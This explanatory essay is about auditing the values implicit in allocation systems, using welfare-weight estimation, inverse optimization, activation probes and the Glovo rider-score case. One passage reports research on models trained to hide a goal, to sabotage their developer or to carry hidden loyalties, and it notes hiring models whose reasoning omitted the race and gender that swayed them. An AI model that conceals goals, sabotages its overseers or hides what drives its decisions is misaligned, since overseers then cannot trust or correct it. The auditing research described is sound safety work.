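An investigator may know who received help but not how everyone ranked. The same method can treat this outcome as a ranking with two levels. If A and B get the two flats, the investigator learns six of the ten pairwise comparisons among the five applicants, but not whether A ranked above B or how C, D and E compare.

In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, an earlier version of the study, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) measured the loss of precision. They estimated gains with a machine-learning method and pretended to know only which households ranked in the top half. The estimates are in steps of 1%, with standard errors in brackets.

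| Welfare weight | Full ranking | Recipients only |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | −12.4 (4.2) | −9.7 (61.1) |
| Income (logarithm) | −14.3 (5.4) | −8.2 (32.7) |
| Each household member | 5.6 (2.1) | 3.3 (18.8) |

The estimate for indigenous households changed little, but its standard error became nearly 15 times as large. Taken at face value, that error is consistent with a weight anywhere from about a quarter of other households' to three times theirs. The 2025 version repeats the analysis with actual eligibility for PROGRESA, and the estimate for indigenous households becomes positive, with an interval that almost includes zero. In this case, a list of recipients was therefore not enough to establish even whether indigenous households counted for more or less than others.

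### Choosing what counts as a benefit

The weights also depend on how the investigator measures benefit. Björkegren and colleagues used the logarithm of consumption, which treats a 10% rise as equally good for a poor family and a less poor one. When they counted every peso equally, the weight on indigenous households became positive, though still much smaller relative to the other weights than one would expect from the ranking alone. The logarithm includes some concern for the poor in the measure of benefit, whereas that concern has to appear in the weights if every peso counts equally. Two investigators could therefore agree on every household's consumption and place in the ranking, and still disagree about whether PROGRESA favoured indigenous households. The finding that the ranking greatly exaggerates any favour is more secure.

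A widely discussed 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and three co-authors had already found a similar problem in an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. An objective that measures one thing in place of another is a *proxy objective*. Race was not among the inputs, but care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. They therefore received lower scores than equally sick White patients. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

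The algorithm counted every predicted dollar equally. Suppose two patients are equally sick, but the predicted costs are $10,000 for one and $8,000 for the other. An investigator who measures benefit in dollars finds that the patients have equal weights, while one who measures it by sickness finds that the second patient counts for only 80% as much. Both calculations are correct, and the second shows how the choice of proxy affected that patient. Neither shows that anyone meant Black patients to count for less, or that the software contained a lower weight for them.

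Obermeyer and his co-authors worked with the developer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. A 2024 US health department rule gave hospitals and insurers receiving federal money until May 2025 to start looking for and reducing discrimination in their patient-care tools.

Designers have also begun to estimate how much difference help would make, as in the Los Angeles housing proposal and ARMMAN's phone calls. But these estimates can still rely on proxies. ARMMAN's index measures benefit by whether a mother listens to the messages, which is only a proxy for her health and her baby's.

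Besides comparing people with equal needs, auditors can now estimate weights. Björkegren and colleagues call this kind of analysis a *value audit* in their VoxDev summary, *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026). They suggest that a local charity could audit a proposed vaccine plan and present the results at a public hearing.

### Why many objectives fit the same choices

*Inverse optimization* means working backwards from decisions to an objective. In *Inverse Optimization*, Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) say an objective fits a decision if the decision is optimal under it. Many objectives usually fit. Analysts commonly choose the one closest to a guess they supply in advance, so the result depends partly on that guess.

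More data of the same kind may not help. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) shows that when the objective and constraints are linear, a cone of objectives leads to the same best decision, even if that decision is unique, and observing it again cannot shrink the cone. Suppose a city allocates two flats among the same five applicants every week and always picks A and B. Any values that put both of them above C, D and E fit this choice, so seeing it repeated would not narrow down the values. Different applicants or a different number of flats would be informative.

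Even an investigator who knew the exact number that the objective attaches to each person would know only the product of a weight and a benefit. Separating the two requires an estimate of the benefit from another source, which the PROGRESA trial supplied.

The objective may also have a different form from the one the investigator assumes. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) describes a planner who accepts lower average welfare to raise welfare at the bottom of the distribution. This planner gives more of the treatment to Black people than a planner who maximizes the average, although the objective contains no equity weights and does not refer to groups. An investigator who fitted one weight per race might conclude that Black people's gains count for more, when the planner is responding to low welfare. Conversely, Björkegren and colleagues warn that an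 analyst who leaves race out of the model can mistake a racially biased policy for a preference for some level of income.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* applies the same idea to repeated decisions, and tries to recover the reward that a decision-maker is maximizing. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, sets out a well-known obstacle. Take any reward r(s, a) for action a in state s, choose any function Φ of the state, and form the new reward

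r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × expected value of Φ in the next state.

The best decisions stay the same. Suppose the planner phoning Meena earns one point for each week she listens, with γ = 0.8. If Φ is −1 when she is listening and 0 when she isn't, the new reward is 0.8 times her chance of listening next week, with nothing added for listening this week. A planner maximizing the new reward would phone her in the same weeks as before. But if nobody calls, the new reward is 0.56 for a week in which she listens and 0.16 for a week in which she doesn't, compared with 1 and 0 under the original.

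Kang reports that this is the only ambiguity if the investigator knows the discount factor, the chances of moving between states and the rule that turns values into choices. Economists usually remove it by setting the reward for one action in each state, such as leaving a person alone, to zero. This convention makes the answer unique, but the choices provide no evidence that the reward is actually zero. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, likewise point out that several rewards can fit even unlimited data equally well.

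### If the estimated gains are wrong

An error in the estimated benefits causes an error in the inferred weights. Suppose A's benefit is 9 and B's is 9.5, but the investigator estimates B's at 7. If the system serves B before A, the investigator reports that B counts for at least 29% more than A, although equal weights explain the choice.

PROGRESA is a favourable case because it chose at random which villages started first. Even so, 14% of the households in the ranking were ineligible, so Björkegren and colleagues had to predict their gains from those of eligible households. The results were similar when they left the ineligible households out, used a more flexible method to estimate gains, or corrected for noise in the estimates. They had no such check for unmeasured outcomes, which the method treats as having no value to the policy.

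It also matters whose estimates the auditor uses. If a housing optimizer wrongly predicts that B's benefit is 10, it will put B first while counting everyone equally. The auditor can use the optimizer's predictions to infer the weights in its objective, or accurate estimates of the real gains to infer the weights that would justify its decisions. Both can be useful, but a difference between them indicates a mistaken prediction, which needs a different remedy from a biased objective.

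### If people affect one another

The method assigns each household its own benefit, regardless of who else is served. When C cared for D, the optimizer housed those two instead of A and B. An investigator who knew only the separate benefits would see that D, with a benefit of 4, was housed instead of A, with a benefit of 9, and would conclude that D's weight was at least 2.25 times A's, even though the objective contains no such weight.

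Constraints can produce the same error. When one flat had to go to a local applicant, D got it ahead of B, whose benefit was 7. The choice looks like a weight of at least 1.75 for D, but the quota caused it. Differences in how much space households need can mislead an investigator in the same way.

In PROGRESA, families that received cash shared some of it with neighbours through gifts and loans. This would barely affect the comparison between families if they all shared equally. But if indigenous families shared more, for example, part of their apparent weight would reflect benefits to other people. Björkegren and colleagues could measure only the average amount of sharing from the trial, so they could not check whether some families shared more than others.

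### If the system is not optimizing

The method produces weights even for a ranking that wasn't designed to maximize anything. If a city housed people in order of application, and older people tended to apply earlier, the method would assign a higher weight to age. The PROGRESA score was a formula for approximating which households were poor, and it did not estimate how much any household would gain. The value of 6.07 for consumption therefore shows that the score tended to favour households that gained more, for whatever reason. For this reason, Björkegren and colleagues describe their results as values "consistent with" the policy.

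Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine how much the assumed link between reward and behaviour can differ from the real one before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that when the link itself is unknown, behaviour cannot be split uniquely into a reward and a way of pursuing it. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, and neither does observing the agent in more environments. A system that serves B before A may give B more weight, may overestimate B's benefit, or may be serving whoever gains least. Choosing between these explanations requires an assumption or evidence beyond the system's choices.

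That evidence can be easier to get from software than from a person. If an optimizer takes estimated benefits as an input, an investigator with access can change them while keeping everything else about the applicants the same. Suppose A's benefit stays at 9 and the investigator lowers B's from 7. If the system switches to A when B's benefit falls below 6, B's weight is 1.5 times A's, provided the objective multiplies weights by benefits. Repeating the test with A's benefit at 18 would check that assumption, because the switch should then come at 12. If it comes at 15 instead, B is getting a fixed credit of 3, as a local applicant might under a quota. If B's benefit makes no difference at any level, the system isn't weighing benefits. A neural network that reads whole files and outputs names has no such input to change, so the same test would require finding where, if anywhere, the network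 encodes the benefit.

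## Finding a valuation inside a network and showing that it is used

An investigator with access to a network's activations can look directly for a represented valuation, a value for each person that the network both encodes and uses. Researchers have tried methods for doing this on networks that plan delivery routes, play simple games, solve maths problems and screen job applicants. None of these networks divides a fixed number of places among people, so the results show how well the methods work but not how often allocation networks contain valuations.

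### Choosing what to look for

The investigator must first choose which quantity to look for. Candidates include the expected benefit, the benefit minus the shadow price, the Whittle index and the strengths fitted to past choices. Several of these may rank people in the same order, so a probe trained to predict one could be detecting another.

Recording the activations for the same person in different pools and with different budgets helps separate the candidate quantities. In the earlier example with benefits of 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2, applicant C's benefit is 6 however many flats there are, but C's benefit minus the usual shadow price is −1 with one flat, 0 with two and 2 with three. If the activations carry a number for C that stays at 6 as the supply changes, the network encodes the benefit. If the number rises with the supply, the network encodes something closer to C's distance from the cut-off.

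What a probe finds also depends on which layer it reads. Many networks that choose from a list end by computing a number for each candidate and picking the highest. In an allocation network of this kind, a probe on the last layer would certainly find a number for each applicant, because engineers designed the network to compute one. That number is close to an explicit score, although the software usually discards it after the choice. It may also depend on who else is in the pool, in which case it describes one decision rather than the person. The investigator should therefore record several layers and check whether the same person gets a similar reading in different pools.

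### Training a probe and checking it

The usual tool is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If h is the list of activations for one person and w is the list of weights, the probe's reading is

w·h + c,

where c is a constant. Training chooses w and c so that the readings come as close as possible to the chosen quantity. The investigator then tests the probe on people it has not seen. Suppose the investigator records 1,000 applicants in 20 pools each. If records of the same applicant appear in both the training set and the test set, the probe can learn to recognize that applicant and repeat the right value. All 20 records of a person therefore have to go into the same set.

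Three comparisons help to interpret the probe's accuracy:

- **Raw inputs.** The investigator trains the same kind of probe on the applicants' files. If it does equally well, the network has not made the quantity any easier to read.
- **An untrained network.** Even layers with random weights mix the inputs in ways that can make a quantity easier to read. A probe on the trained network should do better than one on the same network before training.
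- **Shuffled labels.** The investigator gives each person someone else's value at random, keeps it the same across pools and retrains the probe. If the probe still predicts the values in the test set, it must be memorizing people, and the test is faulty.

A probe can pass all of these checks without showing that the network uses what the probe reads. A score is a function of the inputs, so wherever the inputs are available, a probe may be able to compute the score itself. Suppose a network receives Ana's, Ben's and Carla's chances of being housed with and without a flat, but gives the flats to whoever applied first. If its early layers pass on both chances for each person, a linear probe can subtract one from the other and get the exact gains of 30, 50 and 40 percentage points, even though the network itself has no valuation.

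In that example, the comparison with raw inputs would reveal the problem. The comparison would not help if the network computed the gains but did not use them. This might well happen if engineers first trained the network to predict housing outcomes and later retrained it to run a lottery.

### What probes have found in routing networks

Neural routing solvers are probably the best-studied networks that resemble an allocator. They choose the order in which a vehicle visits a set of stops, usually by computing a number for each unvisited stop and picking the stop with the highest. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, tested three such solvers, AM, POMO and LEHD.

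They first tested whether a linear probe could predict the distance from the current stop to a candidate next stop. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. With AM's initial representation of the map coordinates, R² was about 0. With activations from the solvers' final probed layers, it was 0.25 for AM, 0.20 for POMO and 0.94 for LEHD. When they let the probe multiply activations together, R² for AM's initial representation rose to 0.71. The solver had not changed, so the more flexible probe must have been computing most of the distance itself.

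A second task was to distinguish the next stop on the best route from one that was merely close. Even the flexible probe scored only 0.52 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on the initial representation. It scored between 0.83 and 0.86 on the later activations of the three solvers, so the layers had added information that the probe could not easily compute from the coordinates.

*Beyond Solving* (Narad, Boussioux and Wagner, 2026) is the study that comes closest to looking for a value for each person. Suppose a driver has 100 deliveries but time for only 99. The best stop to drop is the one whose removal shortens the route most. This is like measuring an applicant's value by how the total changes when they leave the pool. Narad and colleagues found the right answers by removing each stop in turn and having a conventional solver plan a new route. They then trained probes to rank the stops from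 a routing network's activations. The table gives the share of cases in which the best stop to drop was among the top five.

| Basis for the ranking | 100 stops | 500 stops | 100 customers, limited vehicle capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 30.9% | 34.1% | 8.0% |
| Activations | 69.8% | 25.0% | 7.1% |
| Both | 69.6% | 32.9% | 8.1% |
| Simple rule without a probe | 65.5% | 19.5% | 7.3% |

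With 100 stops, the activations were far more useful than the raw inputs. With 500, they were less useful. With limited vehicle capacity, the case closest to allocation under a budget, they made almost no difference. An investigator who tested only the first case would have thought that such networks generally encode the cost of each stop.

Even the result for 100 stops doesn't show that the network uses the saving from dropping a stop. Its task is to visit every stop, so the saving has no obvious use. It is probably readable because it depends on distances and neighbouring stops, which the task does require. Narad and colleagues wanted a quick way to answer planners' questions, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the network uses the information.

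### Changing the value and predicting the result

The next step is a causal intervention. To raise a person's reading by an amount Δ without changing their file, the investigator adds

Δw / |w|²

to that person's activations, where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. This is the smallest change that raises the reading by Δ. The later layers then run as usual and produce a new allocation.

If the network serves the people with the highest values, the readings predict how large the change has to be. This table shows the predictions for the five applicants.

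| Applicant | Reading | Increase needed to get the only flat | Increase needed to get one of two flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | None | None |
| B | 7 | More than 2 | None |
| C | 6 | More than 3 | More than 1 |
| D | 4 | More than 5 | More than 3 |
| E | 2 | More than 7 | More than 5 |

With two flats, B should always be the one who loses out, even if C's reading rises above A's. If C displaces A instead, or gets a flat after any increase, however small, the direction affects the decision but does not work like a value on a common scale. If the change helps C against some applicants but not others with similar readings, the network may be using several local rules.

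Any change to the activations might disturb the network, so the investigator repeats the test with changes of the same size in random directions. With 128 activations per person, a typical random change moves the reading about 9% as much as a change along w, so it should alter the allocation much less often. The investigator should also keep the readings within the range that real applicants produce, because they may learn little about ordinary decisions from the network's response to an impossible applicant.

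In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) applied a test of this kind to routing solvers, which they believe had not been done before. They began with probes that predicted which stop a solver would choose several steps later. For LEHD, the probe was right about 80% of the time two steps ahead and remained useful up to four or five steps ahead. The probes did much worse on AM and POMO.

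Askari and colleagues then took LEHD's second choice for the next stop and worked out where the route would go from there. They strengthened the signals for the stops two to five steps later on that route, without changing the activations of the two stops competing to be next. This shifted LEHD's preference towards the second choice. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect, and neither did changes to stops much further along. This is good evidence that LEHD uses what it encodes about later stops, because the researchers edited one part of the plan and correctly predicted the effect on another.

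They also replaced the activations for the start of the route with those of another stop. When the other stop lay in nearly the opposite direction, LEHD tended to visit the remaining stops in reverse order, while POMO's order barely changed. An investigator could similarly swap the activations of two applicants, but a swap transfers everything the network encodes about them, so it cannot isolate the effect of a valuation.

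### When a network encodes something but may not use it

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, used reinforcement learning to train networks to control small machines with a hidden state. At each step, either the network or chance produces a symbol, which can change the state. In one task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the network earns a reward if the final count is even. Because Allchin knew the rules of each machine, he could calculate the best possible reward and compare the probe's readings with the true state.

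He tested 153 randomly generated machines, after confirming that the network could represent the state if he trained it to do so directly. When he trained the networks on rewards instead, they failed to learn the state well for 106 of the machines, and they earned at least 85% of the best possible reward on only two of those 106. This supports the argument that a network that performs well will usually represent the quantity its task depends on. But the machines had only three to seven states, and a network that allocates housing could have many more ways of performing well.

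Allchin then edited the activations to indicate a different state and checked whether the network took the action appropriate to that state. In seven networks trained with an added objective to make them encode the state, the edits produced the predicted action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size. The results were less consistent in five networks trained on rewards alone, all on the same task. The edits worked in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits, and in two of the five networks they worked no better than random edits, even though the state was easy to decode on this task. The five networks differed only in the random elements of their training, so an agency that retrained its allocator could not assume that an earlier audit still applied.

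Language models that reason in writing before they act are harder to test. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small maze. They gave each state of the maze a value equal to a weighted sum of the model's activations, and chose the weights that best explained its moves. The values predicted 29.2% of held-out moves when computed from activations before the written reasoning, and 45.2% when computed from activations just after it. Guessing among the four directions would get 25%.

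Like any valuation inferred from behaviour, these values could predict every move even if the model never computed them. Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's move by adding a direction associated with another move to the activations for the last 12 tokens (words or parts of words) of its reasoning. This produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing all the activations for those tokens with ones from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

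Changing the text was much more effective than editing the activations. The researchers added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second choice was correct. The model always switched if the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 70% at that point, and switched in 62.5% of cases if the probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6% of cases. Okcu and colleagues point out that the failed activation edits do not prove that the model ignores the information in its activations. For example, it may have used earlier parts of its reasoning, which the edits left unchanged. If an agency uses such a model to allocate housing, an investigator should try changing the written reasoning as well as the activations.

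### Removing the value

Another way to test for use is to remove the value and see whether the decisions change. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, did this with what they call *value neurons*. The value here is a language model's chance of answering a question correctly, not the worth of a person. They trained a probe to predict that chance from the model's activations, and it predicted about as well from fewer than 1% of the activations in a layer.

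Setting the most important 1% of these activations to zero, one layer at a time, reduced a Qwen model's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over the four layers tested. Zeroing the same number of activations gave 74.6% accuracy when they were chosen at random and 76.4% when they were chosen because they predict the next word. Zeroing the value neurons in one layer reduced accuracy on three reasoning tests by 16 to 40 percentage points, but changed the results on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points.

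The model's reasoning clearly depends on these activations, but that does not show that they serve as an estimate of value. Xu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary. They note that value neurons may overlap with unusually large activations, and removing those could disrupt a model whatever they encode. A more specific test would raise the estimated chance of success and check for a predicted response, such as the model stopping earlier to give its answer.

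*Erasure* removes information more selectively. It aims to change the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from reading a chosen quantity. If the quantity is membership of one of two groups, making the average activations of the two groups identical is enough, and a method called LEACE does this exactly. For a number such as expected benefit, every activation must have zero correlation with it. If an allocation network relies on expected benefit, then after erasure it should still hand out the right number of flats and reject ineligible applicants, but its choice among eligible applicants should no longer follow the benefit. If it starts giving out too many flats, the erasure has damaged something else.

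### Erasing race and gender from hiring decisions

A related method has already worked on decisions about people. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models which job applicants to interview. They varied the race and gender suggested by the résumés and told the models not to discriminate. This instruction was enough to prevent bias in a simple test, but when they added details about the company or told the models to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

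To find a direction for race, they averaged the activations for Black and White people in a separate set of invented scenarios and took the difference, after adjusting for how much each activation varies. They did the same for gender. If u is such a direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average readings, the edit replaces the activations h with

h − (u·h − b)u.

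Every applicant's reading along u is then the midpoint, b. The researchers made this change in every layer and for every token. They chose the midpoint because setting the reading to zero left some models unable to give valid answers.

In the four edited models, the gap in interview rates always fell below 2.5 percentage points and usually below 1. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the overall acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 percentage points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college, although the directions came from scenarios that did not use colleges as clues. So the models probably infer race from the college and use much the same internal representation of race as in those scenarios.

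This is strong evidence that the models use race and gender in their decisions, but race and gender are at most inputs to a valuation. The models also judged applicants one at a time, with no fixed number of interviews to give out, so they never had to rank applicants against each other.

Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the applicant's apparent race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either. Written reasoning can therefore omit a factor that affects a decision, even though the maze experiment showed that the reasoning itself can strongly influence the decision.

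### How the tests can miss a valuation

A network may hold the same information in more than one place, so removing one copy has little effect. Zhang and colleagues found a clear example in LEHD. They identified two of its 128 final activations for each stop, numbers 31 and 97, as especially important. Before they changed any activations, LEHD's routes were 0.57% longer than the best ones. The table shows the effect of setting one or both of these activations to zero.

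| Activations set to zero | Excess length of the routes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57% |
| 31 | 0.90% |
| 97 | 1.80% |
| 31 and 97 | 60.43% |

LEHD planned almost as well with these two activations alone as with all 128, but an investigator who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered much. An allocation network could similarly hold two copies of each person's expected benefit, so an edit along one direction might not change the allocation. To guard against this, the investigator can erase one direction, train a new probe on what remains and repeat until no probe can recover the value.

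Erasing a value in one layer may not be enough, because later layers could recompute it from the applicant's file. Editing every layer, as Karvonen and Marks did, makes this less likely. But erasing everything that correlates with expected benefit may also remove information about age, health or family size that the network uses for other purposes, so the decisions might change even if the network never combined those facts into a value.

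A probe may also miss a value because of the value's form or location. A linear probe can miss a value that can be read only from a nonlinear combination of activations, such as the product of two. Allchin checked for this with a more flexible probe, which still recovered the state poorly for 103 of the 106 machines. Researchers may also probe the wrong part of the network. Narad and colleagues tested LEHD on a simpler kind of map and ranked the best stop to drop in the top five only 40% of the time, compared with 93% for another solver. They considered this consistent with LEHD's small *encoder*, the part that processes the map before the route begins. LEHD does most of its computation in its *decoder*, which chooses the stops and is where the other two studies found clear signals.

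A failed search is therefore more informative if the investigator knows that the same method finds valuations in similar networks that definitely have them.

### A blind test of the method

Researchers could find out by building allocation networks whose workings they know and giving them to auditors who don't. In a simple version, each network gives one flat to one of two applicants. There would be three basic kinds:

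- **A known score.** One part of the network reduces each applicant's file to a single number, and the part that makes the decision receives only the two numbers. Training an ordinary network to imitate a score's choices would not be enough, because it might reach the same choices in another way.
- **A lottery.** The network reads the files but gives each applicant an equal chance. Expected benefit may still be easy to decode, so auditors who treat decoding as proof will raise a false alarm. The network may also give each applicant a random number and pick the higher one. Auditors would need to check whether the number stays with the person from one draw to the next.
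- **Neither.** Applicants belong to three groups, and the network's choices between the groups form a loop, which rules out a single score.

The researchers would have to give all the networks the same outward structure and spread the known score over many activations, so that auditors could not find the score from the layout.

Researchers can tell these three kinds apart from their choices alone, so the test also needs a network that makes exactly the same choices as the scoring network but has no score. With 200 possible applicants, researchers could store the winner of each of the 19,900 pairs and build a network that looks up the answer. They could then distinguish the two networks only by examining the activations. Before seeing the result of each edit, the auditors should write down the choice they expect.

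With ten networks of each of the four kinds, 30 would have no valuation of the applicants. Even if the auditors raised no false alarms on those 30, their actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%. The researchers should also report how often auditors missed the known score, since a method that never finds anything would also raise no false alarms.

In a similar exercise in 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to have a goal and keep it secret, then challenged human teams to discover the goal. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later attempt with AI auditors. A single AI auditor succeeded in 13% of runs, and combining the findings of many raised this to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were essential to success. The figures may not carry over to other models, because Anthropic also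 used this exercise while developing the auditors.

Every model in that exercise had a hidden goal, so the exercise could not measure how often auditors would report one that wasn't there. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide the sabotage. For comparison, they included two models that they had not trained to sabotage. A human auditor had two hours to examine the results of about 2,100 automated tests and classified all five models correctly, which someone tossing a coin for each model would do one time in 32.

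The AI auditor's summary and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual tests, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of results. Auditors of an allocation network could similarly miss a valuation if they looked only at the average effect of their edits, since the network might use it only in close cases or for some kinds of applicant.

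A larger test suggests that results also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. An AI auditor that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and had been trained less thoroughly to conceal it, but did not help consistently with the others. An allocation network that only outputs names cannot answer questions or continue a text, so its auditors would depend more on examining activations, which was less effective in this test.

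Anthropic acknowledges that planted behaviours may differ from those that models develop during ordinary training, and the same is true of planted scores. If researchers force a network to pass its decision through one number, that number is probably easier to find than a valuation that a network develops by itself and combines differently for different decisions. The detection rate in a test with planted scores would therefore probably be higher than the rate for allocation networks in use.

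## What outsiders can establish about a deployed system

Auditors can edit a network's activations only if its owner gives them a copy. Tenants, drivers, journalists and regulators usually start with much less, and which kinds of valuation they can establish depends on what they can get.

| What the auditor has | Can confirm | Can rule out | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people's outcomes | Nothing about valuations | A stated rule that the outcomes contradict | Every kind of valuation |
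| Matched test cases | That a particular detail affects decisions; a behavioural valuation of the test cases | A single score for the test cases, if the choices keep forming the same loop | Whether the system stores or computes a score |
| Full decision logs | A behavioural valuation, under the conditions in the logs | A behavioural valuation, under the same conditions | Implied and represented valuations |
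| The objective, the constraints and the estimates that go into them | An implied valuation | An implied valuation | Whether the system's choices follow the objective |
| The trained network | A represented valuation; a behavioural one under any conditions the auditor tries | A behavioural valuation; a represented one only in the forms and places searched | The objective used in training |

Suppose a city houses Ben and turns Ana away. A questionnaire, an optimizer, a lottery or a queue could each produce that result. If the city says it houses people strictly in order of application, but Ana applied first, an outsider can tell from these outcomes that the claim is false, but not how the city actually chooses.

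Matched test cases are applications that differ in one detail, like the résumés Karvonen and Marks used to test language models for bias. These cases work best if the auditor controls the whole applicant pool. In a live system, real applicants come and go between tests, which can change who wins. Submitting each version many times in random order helps, but a fictitious applicant who wins may take a place from a real one.

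An auditor working from decision logs needs them to include the people who lost out, the information the system had about everyone, and the number of places available. An auditor who has the system's objective instead still has to check that the software uses it and that a network trained on it did not learn a different one.

An explicit score has no separate row because the evidence for it is a number in a database, a program or a message between computers. Researchers in Italy looked for such a number in an app for couriers.

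### The search for a hidden score at Glovo

Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo, had 19,000 riders in 2021, according to Reuters' *Italian watchdog takes aim at delivery firm's gig-worker algorithms* (2021). Riders booked shifts in advance, and those with a higher "excellence score" could book first. *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis by the law firm Portolano Cavallo, gives the score's original weights: 35% for working at busy times, 35% for productivity, 15% for customers' ratings, 10% for orders delivered and 5% for ratings from Glovo's business partners.

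In June 2021 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho €2.6 million. According to the Garante's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, the company's privacy notice did not mention that it scored riders automatically. Foodinho also gave riders no adequate way to contest the results or have a person review them. The same was true of Jarvis, the system that assigned orders during a shift. A Milan court annulled the decision in 2022, but Italy's highest court overturned that ruling in 2023, and the decision became final when Foodinho did not pursue the case.

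The research group Tracking Exposed examined Glovo's courier app. According to EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, the investigators posed as a courier, ran the app on a modified version of Android that let them watch its hidden behaviour, and analysed the data it sent. *Exercising workers rights in algorithmic management systems* (Agosti, Bronowicka and colleagues, 2023) reported that the app tracked riders outside working hours, shared their location with undisclosed companies, and attached a number to each rider's profile that did not match the excellence score. AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo* reported that this second score was active and rated couriers' performance. Glovo declined to comment on it.

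The Garante's inspectors examined the app and its databases in July 2023. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) records that they found the excellence score and a separate "rating" in the data passing between the app and Glovo's servers. The company first said it did not know what the rating meant. The inspectors then found a database table of ratings calculated from customer feedback. The company explained that these values, between 0 and 1, belonged to a business model that Glovo did not use in Italy, although the system still generated them for Italian riders. The number sent to the app was left over from an older version, and since 2021 every rider had received the same value, 4.5.

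Every rider had the same fixed rating of 4.5, so it could not rank one rider above another and was not a valuation of anyone. The values in the database were explicit scores, but the Garante concluded that Foodinho did not use them in Italy. It still found that the fixed rating broke the rules against holding inaccurate or unnecessary data about people, and Foodinho removed it in January 2024.

The evidence that nothing in Italy used the rating comes largely from the company, Foodinho. Foodinho had also said it did not disconnect Italian riders for handing back too many orders, but the Garante found handed-back orders listed as a reason in the company's disconnection records. A firmer test would be to change a few riders' stored ratings and see whether their shifts or orders changed, as in a causal intervention on a network.

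The rating was a small part of the 2024 decision, in which the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million and also addressed facial recognition, location tracking and automatic disconnection. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) reports that the Garante also ordered the company to prevent discriminatory uses of customer feedback. Foodinho said it would not contest the measures and would pay a reduced fine, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

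### A score that depends on other riders

The excellence score had much clearer consequences than the rating. In Rome and Milan some shifts filled up every day, so riders with low scores could not book them. By 2023 the score combined four measures over a rider's last 28 days on the platform. In Florence, orders delivered counted for 45%, customer ratings for 33%, work in busy shifts for 17% and missed shifts for 5%. Before combining the measures, the software rescaled each one so that the lowest value in the city became 0 and the highest 5.

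A rider's place in the order could therefore change because of other riders. Suppose Paolo and Rita differ only in deliveries and customer ratings. After stretching, Paolo has 3.0 on deliveries and Rita has 2.5, which gives him a lead of 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. Customers approve of 90% of Paolo's deliveries and 92% of Rita's, in a city where riders range from 80% to 100%. Stretching turns these ratings into 2.5 for Paolo and 3.0 for Rita, which gives her a lead of 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.165, so Paolo books first overall. If the riders with the worst ratings then leave, the range becomes 88% to 100%. Rita's lead on ratings grows to 0.83, which is worth 0.275, and she overtakes Paolo although neither has done anything differently.

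The system stores a score for every rider and acts on it, but its choices violate pool independence. An auditor with only the booking records might find that no fixed number per rider explains those choices, and wrongly conclude that the system doesn't use a score. Foodinho has since proposed to drop the stretching.

### Concealed scores and emergent valuations

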